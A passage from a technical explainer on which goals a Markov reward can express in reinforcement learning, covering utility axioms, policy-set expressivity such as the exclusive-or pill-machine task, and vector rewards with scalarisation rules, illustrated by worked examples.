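No discount can represent the shoes, because a right shoe alone is worth zero, and zero multiplied by any discount is still zero. The medicines would need a negative discount, which is outside the allowed range and would turn every later gain into a loss. A discount of zero works for the books, which amounts to ending the task once the agent has one copy.

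Discounting can also represent less extreme redundancy. If the first copy of an item is worth 1 and a second adds 0.2, the discount factor γ is 0.2. But if each shoe alone is worth 0.1 and the pair is worth 1, then 1 = 0.1 + γ × 0.1, so γ would have to be 9, above the usual maximum of 1.

Ending the task after the first book works only if there is nothing else to collect. Suppose a third room holds an umbrella worth 1. An agent that took the first book would get nothing for the umbrella either, because the discount applies to all later rewards, not only the one for the second copy.

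A similar workaround, with a similar drawback, handles the shoes if the designer cares only about complete runs through the corridor. The designer sets the reward to 1 for the right shoe and 0 for the left, with no discount after taking the left shoe and a discount of zero after skipping it. An agent that takes both shoes then correctly gets 1, and every other run correctly gets 0. The only error is in a history that starts in room 2, where a right shoe alone gets 1. The corridor never produces such histories, although the theorem covers them. With the umbrella in a third room, however, an agent that skipped the left shoe would get nothing for the umbrella.

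No such arrangement works for the medicines, because the second is harmful after the first but helpful without it. A Markov reward sets a difference between taking and leaving the medicine in room 2. A discount between 0 and 1 can shrink or erase that difference, but can't reverse its sign.

Bowling and colleagues find that the fifth axiom also fails in a task with two states where the agent should choose a different action in each. In another example, about risk, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. If the designer penalises variance in the total heavily enough, the agent should choose whichever reward it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. They say this goal also violates the fifth axiom. A variance penalty generally violates independence too, but the goal of ending as close as possible to a total of 1 leads to the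 same behaviour and violates only the fifth axiom.

### Memorylessness and additivity

Bowling and colleagues built on Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, who added different axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Their *memorylessness* axiom requires that the ranking of two futures from a given state be the same whatever the agent did before reaching it. They prove that the utility then has the form

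u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h),

where the multiplier m(t) must be positive but may be greater than 1. The reason is that u(h) and u(t·h) now rank all gambles over futures in the same way. Two utility functions that agree on all gambles can differ only in their zero point and their unit. The reward r(t) is the change in the zero point, and m(t) is the change in the unit.

Memorylessness therefore allows the multiplier of 9 for shoes worth 0.1 each. Taking the right shoe is better than leaving it whether or not the agent has the left one, even though having the left one makes the gain nine times as large. The original shoe example violates the axiom because the agent is indifferent about the right shoe until it has the left one. The medicine example also violates it because a preference reverses, and the book example does because a preference becomes a tie.

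To get a plain sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, *additivity*, which forces every multiplier to be 1. Memorylessness covers comparisons between two futures that follow the same past. Additivity also covers gambles in which only one branch contains that past, so it determines how much a future is worth as well as how it ranks. They admit that the axiom is hard to interpret and suggest judging it by its consequences. One consequence is that improving each half of a history separately must improve the whole. In the medicine example, taking the medicine in each room is better than leaving it when that room is considered alone, so additivity would make taking both medicines better than taking neither.

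The table shows which axioms each example satisfies. The fifth axiom here has discounts limited to between 0 and 1.

| Example | Fifth axiom | Memorylessness | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Shoes worth 0.1 each alone | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Medicines | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Books | Holds | Fails | Fails |

Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom with every discount equal to 1 is equivalent to additivity. They also state that the axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if discounts can be zero or any positive number. But their proof assumes a positive discount, and the books are a counterexample when the discount is zero. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, restate memorylessness to cover this case. In their version, an event either leaves the ranking of futures unchanged or is terminal, meaning that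 it makes the person indifferent between all futures. The books satisfy this version.

Shakerinava and colleagues also drop continuity, so that utilities become lists of numbers compared in dictionary order. Rewards become lists and multipliers become matrices, but they still cannot represent the shoes or the medicines. A matrix times a list of zeros is a list of zeros, so a right shoe that is worthless alone still adds nothing to the left one. Each multiplier matrix is either zero or preserves the dictionary order, so a second medicine that is good alone cannot become harmful after the first.

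### One multiplier for everything that follows

Even when a multiplier can represent an interaction, it usually creates others. Suppose the agent can collect objects in any order and only the final bundle matters. Taking object 1 and then object 2 must be worth the same as taking them the other way round, so

r₁ + m₁r₂ = r₂ + m₂r₁.

If neither reward is zero, rearranging gives (m₁ − 1)/r₁ = (m₂ − 1)/r₂. The same must hold for every other pair, so the ratio is the same number K for all the objects, and an object with reward r has multiplier 1 + Kr. The result is Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative utility.

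For the shoes worth 0.1 each, K is 80 and the multiplier is 1 + 80 × 0.1 = 9. An umbrella worth 0.1 on its own would then be worth 0.9 to someone who has a left shoe, even though having the shoe doesn't make the umbrella more useful.

Satiation has the same problem. If the second apple is worth 60 per cent of the first, taking an apple must multiply the value of later rewards by 0.6, so the third apple must be worth 36 per cent of the first. A pear also drops to 60 per cent of its value once the agent has an apple. A multiplier like this can't represent someone who has had enough apples but would enjoy a pear just as much as before.

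### The case for discounts that vary

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a rational agent might need a discount that depends on the state and action. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to routes that jump down sooner or later. With a fixed discount of 0.9, rewards chosen to match the utilities of the best route and these jumps give −30 for staying high and −20 for staying in the middle, reversing their order. Pitis shows that no other fixed discount below 1 works.

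Pitis derives a variable discount from seven axioms. Four are close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and a fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that produce identical results. The sixth, *dynamic consistency*, requires that what the agent plans to do after an action match what it prefers once it has taken that action. The seventh, *horizon continuity*, requires that events far enough in the future stop mattering. The resulting utility again has a reward and a multiplier for each state and action, and the multiplier may exceed 1. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) also derives a discount that varies with state and action, starting from expected utility and dynamic consistency.

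Earlier economists, including Epstein, had derived much the same formula but concluded that the multiplier could never be above 1. They argued that repeating an action with a multiplier above 1 forever would make utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that such repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player cannot make the same opening move repeatedly. In the corridor, the agent can take the left shoe only once, so a multiplier of 9 does not make utility grow without limit.

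Pitis notes that earlier additive models ruled out some kinds of complementarity over time. But Pitis's own framework assumes *Markov preference*, meaning that the ranking of futures from a state does not depend on how the agent reached that state. All three original examples violate this assumption if the state is only the room number. Pitis shows that one can always satisfy it by redefining the states to distinguish histories that lead to different preferences.

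Pitis also proves that some ordinary reward with a fixed discount leads to the same best policy and gives that policy its correct value, though it may give other policies the wrong value. For the shoes worth 0.1 each, Pitis's formula with a discount of 0.9 gives rewards of 0.91 for taking the left shoe, 0.01 for leaving it, 0.1 for taking the right shoe and 0 for leaving it. Taking both shoes then scores 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1, which is correct, but taking only the left shoe scores 0.91 instead of 0.1. An agent that relied on these scores would prefer a guaranteed left shoe to a 50% chance of getting both.

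### Rationality or convenience

Bowling and colleagues treat the fifth axiom differently from the other four, which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They introduce those four as the usual account of rational preferences, and the slides for their talk list only those four as "rationality axioms". The four already allow a reward that depends on the whole history, so Bowling and colleagues add the fifth to get a Markov reward. On this reading, the fifth axiom is a condition for having a simple reward, and violating it is not irrational. Their wording is looser elsewhere. For example, they describe their procedure for finding rewards as translating "rational preferences".

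Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh come closer to defending the restriction on its own merits. They argue that if the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. But prediction and comparison can require different information, as in the corridor when the state is only the room number. When preferences depend on the past, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh themselves suggest adding information about it to the state.

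Bowling and colleagues discuss a condition on consistency over time, called *sequential consistency*, which follows from independence but which they consider much harder to reject. It requires that the ranking of ways to continue a possible history stay the same once that history has become certain, but it lets the ranking differ between one past and another. The patient's preferences about the two medicines satisfy this condition. A patient who plans to take the first medicine and leave the second still wants to leave the second after taking the first, so the plan and the later choice agree. The patient violates the fifth axiom only because they would have taken the second medicine if they had left the first.

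*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) develops a theory of preferences that are coherent (complete, transitive, continuous and dynamically consistent) but can depend on what a person consumed before, for example through a habit. It shows how to evaluate plans recursively under these preferences and how to find the least information about the past that this requires.

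Some critics of the reward hypothesis object to the earlier axioms instead. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that completeness fails for evolution, because there is no fact about whether grass or a grasshopper is better, and that independence fails for an animal that must keep its risks within a limit. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) also questions completeness and independence, and advises designers to ask whether all five axioms suit a goal before they choose a Markov reward. A patient choosing between the medicines may satisfy both completeness and independence, ranking all four outcomes and weighing every gamble by its expected utility, but a Markov reward based on the room number will still get their preferences wrong.

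## Which sets and rankings of policies a reward can single out

A designer may know how an agent should behave without having a utility for every history. For example, a hospital may want a machine to give a patient one pill a day and not mind whether it does so in the morning or the evening. The designer then needs a reward that favours the acceptable policies over all the others.

Abel and colleagues distinguish what a task is from how the designer conveys it to the agent. They define three kinds of task, each for an environment with a fixed discount:

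- A *set of acceptable policies* divides the policies without chance into good and bad ones. A reward expresses the set if all the good policies tie for the highest expected return from the starting state and every bad policy has a lower one.
- An *ordering of policies* can have more than two levels and can leave some pairs unranked. A reward expresses it if the expected returns put the policies in that order.
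- An *ordering of trajectories* ranks histories of a fixed length. A reward expresses it if the returns put the histories in that order.

They also consider a looser test for sets, in which the good policies need not tie as long as each one beats every bad one. The two tests give different results for objects in the corridor, where the state is the room number:

| Example | Acceptable policies | Can they tie for best? | Can they beat the rest? |
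|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | Take both | Yes | Yes |
| Books | Take the first, the second or both | No | Yes |
| Medicines | Take the first or the second, not both | No | No |

A reward of 1 per object makes taking both shoes the single best policy. The same reward ranks all three acceptable book policies (taking either copy or both) above taking nothing, but two copies score higher than one. If the three policies tied at some value V, taking nothing would also tie with them, because the rewards add and its value would be V + V − V = V. Ending the task after the first copy would avoid this tie, but it needs a discount that varies.

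An ordering of policies can be harder to express than a set of policies. In the shoe example, a full ordering must also rank taking one shoe equal to taking none, and no Markov reward can do this while ranking taking both higher.

### The exclusive-or task

The main counterexample in Abel and colleagues has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. They compare this task to *exclusive or*, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The pill machine has the same task. Its states are morning and evening, which alternate whatever it does, and its actions are giving and withholding a pill. Giving a pill only in the morning or only in the evening is acceptable, but giving one at both times is an overdose, and giving none leaves the patient untreated.

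Suppose the machine starts in the morning and the discount is 0.9 per step. Giving a pill earns m in the morning and e in the evening, and withholding one earns 0. Withholding could also earn a reward, but only the difference between the two actions' rewards affects the ranking. Mornings are two steps apart, so their weights add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26. The evenings' weights add up to 0.9 times that, or 4.74.

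| Policy | Acceptable? | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Morning only | Yes | 5.26m |
| Evening only | Yes | 4.74e |
| Both | No | 5.26m + 4.74e |
| Neither | No | 0 |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to 5.26m + 4.74e, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal with a return of V, the unacceptable policies' returns add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so both equal V and all four policies are optimal. The reward also fails the looser test, because if each acceptable policy had a higher return than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger total.

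A different discount would change only the two weights. Abel and colleagues add that no change in how the actions move the agent between the states would help. If both acceptable policies are optimal and visit both states, then either action is optimal in either state, so the unacceptable policies are optimal too. If one of the acceptable policies never visits the second state, it has the same value as the unacceptable policy that differs from it only in that state.

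*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) is mainly about using several rewards at once, but it also gives a general condition for the looser test. The condition depends on how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later times discounted. A single reward can separate the good policies from the bad ones exactly when no random mixture of good policies has the same frequencies as a random mixture of bad ones. Here, a coin toss between "morning only" and "evening only" gives each pill with probability one half, as does a coin toss between "both" and "neither". Comparing lotteries of this kind reveals the sign of an interaction term, but every Markov reward gives these two the same expected return.

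The pill machine's four policies form 15 non-empty sets. For nine of these sets, a reward can make exactly the policies in the set optimal. For 13, a reward can pass the looser test. No reward can pass it for the other two, which are the exclusive-or task and its opposite, in which the machine should do the same thing at both times.

### Always moving in the same direction

Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where an agent moves left, right, up or down and its state is the cell it occupies. The task is to keep moving in any one direction, so there are four acceptable policies. If an episode can start in any cell, a reward that makes "always left" optimal must make left an optimal move in every cell, and the same holds for the other three directions. A reward that makes all four policies optimal therefore makes every move optimal in every cell, so zigzagging is optimal too.

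If every episode starts in the centre, a reward can do better, because the agent's cell shows which way it set off. The reward can be 1 for any move from the centre, for moving right in the cells directly to its right, for moving up in the cells directly above it, and so on. Only straight paths then earn 1 at every step. Even so, no reward can single out exactly the four policies, because some of an agent's moves never affect its return. An agent that always moves right from the centre never visits the cells above the centre, so a policy that differs only in those cells earns the same return.

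In environments where every policy visits every state, the optimal policies under a Markov reward are exactly those that choose from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. Any non-empty lists are possible, since the reward can be 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the others. With four states and three actions, each state has seven possible lists, so rewards can single out 7⁴ = 2,401 sets of deterministic policies. But the 81 deterministic policies form about 2.4 × 10²⁴ non-empty sets.

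Abel and colleagues prove that *some* environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho informally restate the theorem for every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with only one state, every set of policies is a list of allowed actions, and a reward can express any such list.

### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give a method for deciding whether a reward can express a task. It uses a *linear program*, a calculation that finds the best values for unknown quantities when the objective and all the constraints are linear. This works because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weights are the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. For a set of acceptable policies, the steps are:

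1. List the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Calculate the frequencies for the acceptable policies and the fringe.
3. Require the acceptable policies to have equal returns and to beat every fringe policy by at least a margin ε.
4. Search for the rewards that make ε as large as possible, within some limit on the size of the rewards. If ε is positive, those rewards express the task. Otherwise, no rewards do.

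For the pill machine, the fringe consists of "both" and "neither". Let V be the shared return of the two acceptable policies. Beating "neither" requires V ≥ ε. Beating "both", which has a return of 2V, requires V ≥ 2V + ε, or V ≤ −ε. Both conditions can hold only if ε is zero or negative, so no reward expresses the task.

Checking the fringe is enough because a series of improvements, each in a single state, can turn any policy into an optimal one. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy and ends at an acceptable one has to pass through the fringe. The starting policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, which is worse than the acceptable ones. The optimal policy must be acceptable, because improvements leading from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable one would also have to pass through the fringe, where every policy is worse. With four states and three actions, each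 policy has eight neighbours, so two acceptable policies have at most 16 fringe policies among the 79 unacceptable ones.

For orderings, the program has a constraint for each comparison. Abel and colleagues prove that the method runs in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But that size includes the list of policies to compare, which can be very long, since twenty states and three actions give about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Abel and colleagues also prove that finding a reward for an ordering of policies is NP-hard if rewards can take only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, so this version probably has no efficient general method.

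If the agent may face several environments, the designer can put all their constraints into one program. This program may have no solution even if each environment's separate program has one. In one example, an agent should choose action 1 in state A and action 2 in state B. Normally action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so an agent following this policy ends up staying in A. In a second environment the effects are reversed, so it ends up staying in B. A reward that depends only on the state cannot favour A in one environment and B in the other. But a reward that also depends on the action works in both environments if it rewards action 1 in A and action 2 in B.

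### How often a suitable reward exists

Abel and colleagues used the linear program to estimate what share of tasks a Markov reward can express in small environments. Their default environment had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and randomly chosen rules for moving between states, and their default task had two acceptable policies. They then varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of movement, and how much the acceptable policies differed. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each point on their graphs.

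In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the number of acceptable policies rose and as those policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues call the second trend perhaps the most striking, but caution that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose. More sets passed the looser test than the strict one.

The rule about allowed actions helps explain why differences between the policies matter. Suppose every policy visits every state, and a reward makes two acceptable policies optimal. If they differ in one state, no other policy has to be optimal. If they differ in two states, as in the exclusive-or task, two other policies must also be optimal. If they differ in all four states, 14 others must be.

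These shares are for randomly drawn sets, but people do not choose goals at random. Many goals, such as never stepping towards a fire, only specify which actions are allowed in each state, and a reward can express these easily. The experiment therefore shows that inexpressible tasks are common among randomly drawn sets, but it does not show how often designers want an agent to do one.

In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn from a reward produced by the program. The agent moved on a small grid with a goal and a fire, and at each step had a 35 per cent chance of slipping at right angles to its intended direction. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent was to aim sideways and wait for a slip to carry it forward. The agent quickly learned an acceptable policy from the program's reward, but settled on slightly different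 behaviour when given the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

### A single best policy is easy to reward

In one sense, Markov rewards can express any task. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every policy that is deterministic (it involves no chance) and stationary (it always takes the same action in the same state) is optimal under some Markov reward. One such reward is 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The policy then receives 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from it in a state it visits receives less.

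The pill machine's designer could therefore settle for "morning only", with a reward of 1 for giving a pill in the morning and 1 for withholding it in the evening. If the machine learns the best policy, the patient gets one pill a day. But the other policies are then in a bad order:

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Morning only | 10 |
| Both | 5.26 |
| Neither | 4.74 |
| Evening only | 0 |

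"Evening only" is just as good for the patient as "morning only", yet it ranks last, below "both" (an overdose) and "neither" (no treatment). No other Markov reward avoids this, because the returns of "morning only" and "evening only" must have the same sum as the returns of "both" and "neither". If "morning only" has a higher return than each of the two unacceptable policies, "evening only" must have a lower return than either.

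Skalse and Abate argue that the order of imperfect policies matters because an agent often can't find the best policy in a complex environment. In robotics, the designer usually has to accept a merely good policy, so the reward needs to rank the policies that training might produce. The order also matters if circumstances change. If the patient is never awake in the morning, the machine can only give a pill in the evening or give none, and this reward ranks giving none higher.

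### Markov rewards among other ways of stating goals

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating a goal. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They prove whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. They consider only stationary policies, including ones that act randomly. Including random policies makes the test stricter, because a reward that orders the bundles correctly can still misrank gambles over them, as with the shoes worth 0.1 each.

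Fourteen of the other 16 formalisms can express every ranking that Markov rewards can, and more. The other two, temporal logic and long-run average reward, can each express some rankings that Markov rewards cannot, but cannot express some that Markov rewards can.

Subramani and colleagues use a version of the exclusive-or task to show some of the differences. Suppose the pill machine is equally likely to start in the morning or the evening. Several formalisms can then rank the two acceptable policies equally and above the other two:

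- A *reward machine* keeps a limited record of the past. It can pay 1 whenever the machine's action differs from its previous one.
- *Temporal logic* scores a whole history 1 if it satisfies a formula and 0 if it does not. The formula can require a pill after each time without one, and no pill after each time with one.
- An *outer nonlinear* reward applies a function to the expected return. Giving a pill in the morning or withholding it in the evening can earn 1, and the opposite actions −1. The expected returns are then 10 for "morning only", −10 for "evening only" and 0 for the other two, and taking absolute values gives the right ranking.

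*Regularised* reinforcement learning adds a bonus or penalty for how randomly the agent acts in each state. This does not help. The extra terms still add up state by state, so the argument about equal totals still applies.

Temporal logic and discounted Markov rewards can each rank policies in ways the other cannot. Suppose an agent can press a button once, at any time, and the designer wants it never to do so. Under the formula "never press", an agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of pressing at each step scores 0, the same as one that presses at once, because it will almost certainly press the button eventually. Only an agent that never presses scores 1. A discounted return cannot reproduce this jump from 0 to 1, because it changes smoothly as the chance of pressing approaches zero. A long-run average can, but it is unaffected by anything that happens only near the start. Temporal logic, however,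 gives any single history only 0 or 1, so it cannot put three policies in strict order when nothing in the environment or the policies is random.

A more general formalism, expected utility over histories, gives each whole history its own number and averages over chance, so it can represent the shoes, the medicines and the books. Subramani and colleagues prove that applying a function to the ordinary return before averaging is equally expressive. In the corridor, rewards of 1 for the first object and 2 for the second give the four bundles the returns 0, 1, 2 and 3. Because each bundle has a different return, a function can turn these returns into the medicines' utilities of 0, 1, 1 and 0. For long histories, this can require distinguishing almost identical returns, and Subramani and colleagues recognise that a computer with limited precision may be unable to do so.

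Some formalisms are more expressive still. For instance, an outer nonlinear reward can express the goal of giving an outcome at least a 50 per cent chance, with no benefit from raising the chance further, which expected utility over histories cannot express. But Subramani and colleagues note that if only finitely many histories are possible, any ranking of lotteries over them that expected utility cannot represent must violate continuity or independence, and they suggest there may be little to gain from going beyond expected utility. They also suspect that no general method can efficiently optimise the most expressive formalisms. The exclusive-or task needs much less expressive power, since a reward machine can express it by remembering one action.

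## Vector rewards and the rules that combine them

When one Markov reward cannot express a goal, a designer can try several. A *vector reward* gives the agent one number per objective at each step. In the corridor, taking the left shoe might earn a reward of (1, 0) and taking the right shoe (0, 1). The agent adds up the rewards for each objective separately, so the return is also a vector: (0, 0) for neither shoe, (1, 0) or (0, 1) for one of them, and (1, 1) for both.

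These vectors record which objects the agent took, but they don't make the pair worth more than its parts. Any complementarity has to come from the *scalarisation*, the rule that combines the objectives into one number. Depending on the rule, the same four vectors can represent each of the three examples, or objects that don't interact at all:

| Rule for (x, y) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Interaction term | Fits |
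|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Unrelated objects |
| The smaller of x and y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Shoes |
| The larger of x and y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Books |
| The gap between x and y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | Medicines |

Taking the smaller number is Leontief utility again, applied to returns.

### Five rules

Skalse and Abate study rules that rank policies by their expected return on each objective. Suppose a relief drone makes one flight per episode, and the two objectives are the meals it brings to a northern and a southern village. The north route delivers (10, 0), the south route delivers (0, 10), and a middle route, which stops at both villages, delivers (4, 4). The table shows how a weighted sum and four other rules that Skalse and Abate define rank these routes.

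| Rule | How it ranks policies | Settings for the drone | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | By a weighted sum of the expected returns | Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | North |
| Minimum | By the lowest of the expected returns | None | Middle |
| Lexicographic | By one objective, with the other breaking ties | Northern village first | North |
| Threshold | By how many objectives reach a set level | 3 meals each | Middle |
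| Constrained | By one objective, provided the other reaches a set level | Most meals for the south, with at least 3 for the north | Middle |

Under the constrained rule, a policy that misses the required level ranks below every policy that reaches it.

No non-negative weights select the middle route. With weights a and b, the three routes score 10a, 10b and 4(a + b). The larger of 10a and 10b is at least their average, 5(a + b), which is more than 4(a + b) unless both weights are zero. If the middle route brought 6 meals to each village, equal positive weights would select it. Weights of −1 and −1 select the middle route as it stands, with a score of −8 against −10 for the others, but only because they penalise every meal, so staying at base would score higher still, at 0.

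### When one reward can replace a rule

Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace a vector of rewards and the rule that combines them only if the rule ranks policies in the same order as some weighted sum of those rewards. They require the replacement to use the same states, actions and discount, and to rank all policies, including random ones, as the rule does.

The drone example shows why if we add the option of staying at base, which is worth (0, 0). Suppose the single reward is n for flying north, s for flying south, m for the middle route and 0 for staying. A drone that flies north with probability 0.4, flies south with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays at base delivers (4, 4) on average, the same as the middle route. A rule that uses only expected returns ranks these two policies equally, so the single reward must do the same, which gives m = 0.4n + 0.4s. This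 equals a weighted sum of the middle route's meals, with weights n/10 and s/10, and the same weights give the right rewards for the other options. Under the minimum rule, flying north, flying south and staying at base all tie at 0, so n and s must both be 0. Then m is also 0, even though the minimum rule ranks the middle route higher than the other options.

In larger environments, a policy's expected return on each objective is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Skalse and Abate's proof applies similar reasoning to those frequencies.

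The theorem covers the order of all policies, and a designer who cares about only a few of them may not need a reward that reproduces the whole order. If the drone has to fly, a reward of 4 for the middle route and 0 for the others ranks the three routes exactly as the minimum rule does. But this reward amounts to giving each meal a weight of −2 and adding 20. It gives 0 to a coin toss between north and south, which the minimum rule ranks first because it averages (5, 5).

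Skalse and Abate derive a corollary for each nonlinear rule. The exceptions are cases where the rule has nothing left to combine:

| Rule | When one Markov reward can replace it |
|---|---|
| Minimum | One objective is never higher than any other, whatever the policy |
| Lexicographic | All objectives that vary rank policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders |
| Threshold | For each objective, either every policy reaches the level or none does |
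| Constrained | Both objectives rank policies alike, every policy reaches the level, or no policy exceeds it |

A very large weight on the northern village often leads to the same best policy as a lexicographic rule. But with a weight of 1,000 for the north and 1 for the south, the drone would give up 0.001 of an expected northern meal for 2 southern ones, which the lexicographic rule forbids.

The theorem also assumes that all objectives share one discount. Skalse and Abate cite work by Silviu Pitis and two co-authors showing that when discounts differ, even a plain sum of the objectives can require a policy that changes over time. For example, suppose that at each step an agent can earn either a reward of 2 on an objective with a discount of 0.5, or a reward of 1 on an objective with a discount of 0.9. After discounting, these rewards are worth 2 and 1 at the first step, 1 and 0.9 at the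 second, and 0.5 and 0.81 at the third. The agent should therefore switch objectives after two steps, even if its state never changes.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people. If each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's theorem replaces people with objectives and outcomes with histories. It is not a special case of Harsanyi's, because he assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every gamble over them. A reinforcement learning task can have infinitely many histories, and its policies can produce only some of the possible gambles.

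Objections to Harsanyi's theorem also apply to weighted sums of rewards. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that if only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin for it may be fairer than giving it to one of them. A weighted sum can't rank the toss above both certain outcomes, because its score for the toss is the average of their scores. For the same reason, it can't represent a preference for sending the drone north or south at random over always sending it in the same direction.

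### Combining averages or averaging combinations

The coin toss looks good under the minimum rule because the rule uses averages. On any particular flight, one of the villages gets nothing.

| Policy | Minimum of the average returns | Average of the minimum returns |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between north and south | 5 | 0 |

Researchers call the measure in the middle column the *scalarised expected return* and the one in the right column the *expected scalarised return*. The two are equal under a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Under other rules they can lead to different choices. In this example, the coin toss scores better on the minimum of the averages, while the middle route scores better on the average of the minimums.

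A rule that combines average rewards can't represent the interaction between the two shoes. An even chance of both shoes or neither gives an average reward of 0.5 for each shoe, and so does an even chance of the left shoe alone or the right shoe alone. Any rule that uses only these averages, even a nonlinear one, must score the two lotteries equally. Taking the smaller of the two rewards in each run and then averaging gives the correct values, 0.5 for the first lottery and 0 for the second.

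Combining averages is appropriate when the results of different runs are pooled. If a shop collects the shoes from a thousand runs, it can pair a left shoe from one run with a right shoe from another, so the smaller average is the number of pairs it can expect per run. Similarly, if meals keep for weeks, the villages may prefer the coin toss to the middle route. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) repeats a guideline from earlier work that combining averages suits policies that will run many times, while averaging the combined results suits a single run. But repetition isn't enough if the results can't be pooled. For example, a patient who takes both medicines on half of all days gains nothing from taking neither on the other days.

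An agent that combines each run's returns into one score, then averages the scores, generally has to remember the rewards it has already collected. Kim and colleagues give an example with options worth (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). Their scoring rule amounts to multiplying a run's two returns. The best option is (4, 4), with a product of 16 against 9 for the others. But if the agent already has (2, 0), the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, so (1, 9) is now the best option. With a weighted sum, earlier rewards would never change the choice.

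When a rule combines expected returns, an agent may need to randomise rather than use memory. Skalse and Abate suggest that the minimum rule can require memory, because an agent choosing between two kinds of reward should pick the one it has less of. That is true when the rule is applied to the returns from a single run, but for expected returns, tossing a coin at every step works at least as well. If each step yields 1 unit of either kind and the discount factor is 0.9, tossing a coin gives expected returns of 5 and 5, while strict alternation gives 5.26 and 4.74, and so a lower minimum.

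Kim and colleagues tested both orders of combining and averaging returns on a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid. The policy trained by combining returns first and then averaging served both groups in every episode. The policy trained by averaging first served only one group per episode, chosen at random. In one situation, after three deliveries to the first group, the combine-first policy switched to the second group, while the average-first policy continued with the first. In a maze with three goals, averaging first produced a total expected return of 214 across the goals, while combining first produced only 86 but varied much less between runs. Kim and colleagues also define objectives that transform the returns within each run, average them, and then combine the averages. In the taxi task, these objectives led to behaviour between the two extremes.

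Even with one objective, a Markov reward cannot capture some transformations of each run's return. A designer might want the square root of the total number of apples, so that later apples count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all histories in the same order, their returns can differ only in their zero point and unit, provided that the discount is at least 0.5 and any sequence of states and actions counts as a possible history. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root, logarithm or exponential of another's return. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. The reward for the last step can then depend on the whole path, but the designer has to know the environment in detail, and the same reward would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

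### Thresholds for acceptable policies

A designer who only wants to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones can use several rewards with a threshold for each. Miura counts a policy as acceptable if its expected return on every reward reaches the threshold, and shows that two rewards are enough for the exclusive-or task. For the pill machine, one reward is 1 for each pill and the other is −1, with a discount of 0.9 and thresholds of 2 and −8. A policy is then acceptable if its expected discounted total of pills is between 2 and 8.

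| Policy | Discounted pills | Within 2 to 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 5.26 | Yes |
| Evening only | 4.74 | Yes |
| Both | 10 | No |
| Neither | 0 | No |

One Markov reward with one threshold can't do this. It could require at least 2 pills or at most 8, but not both.

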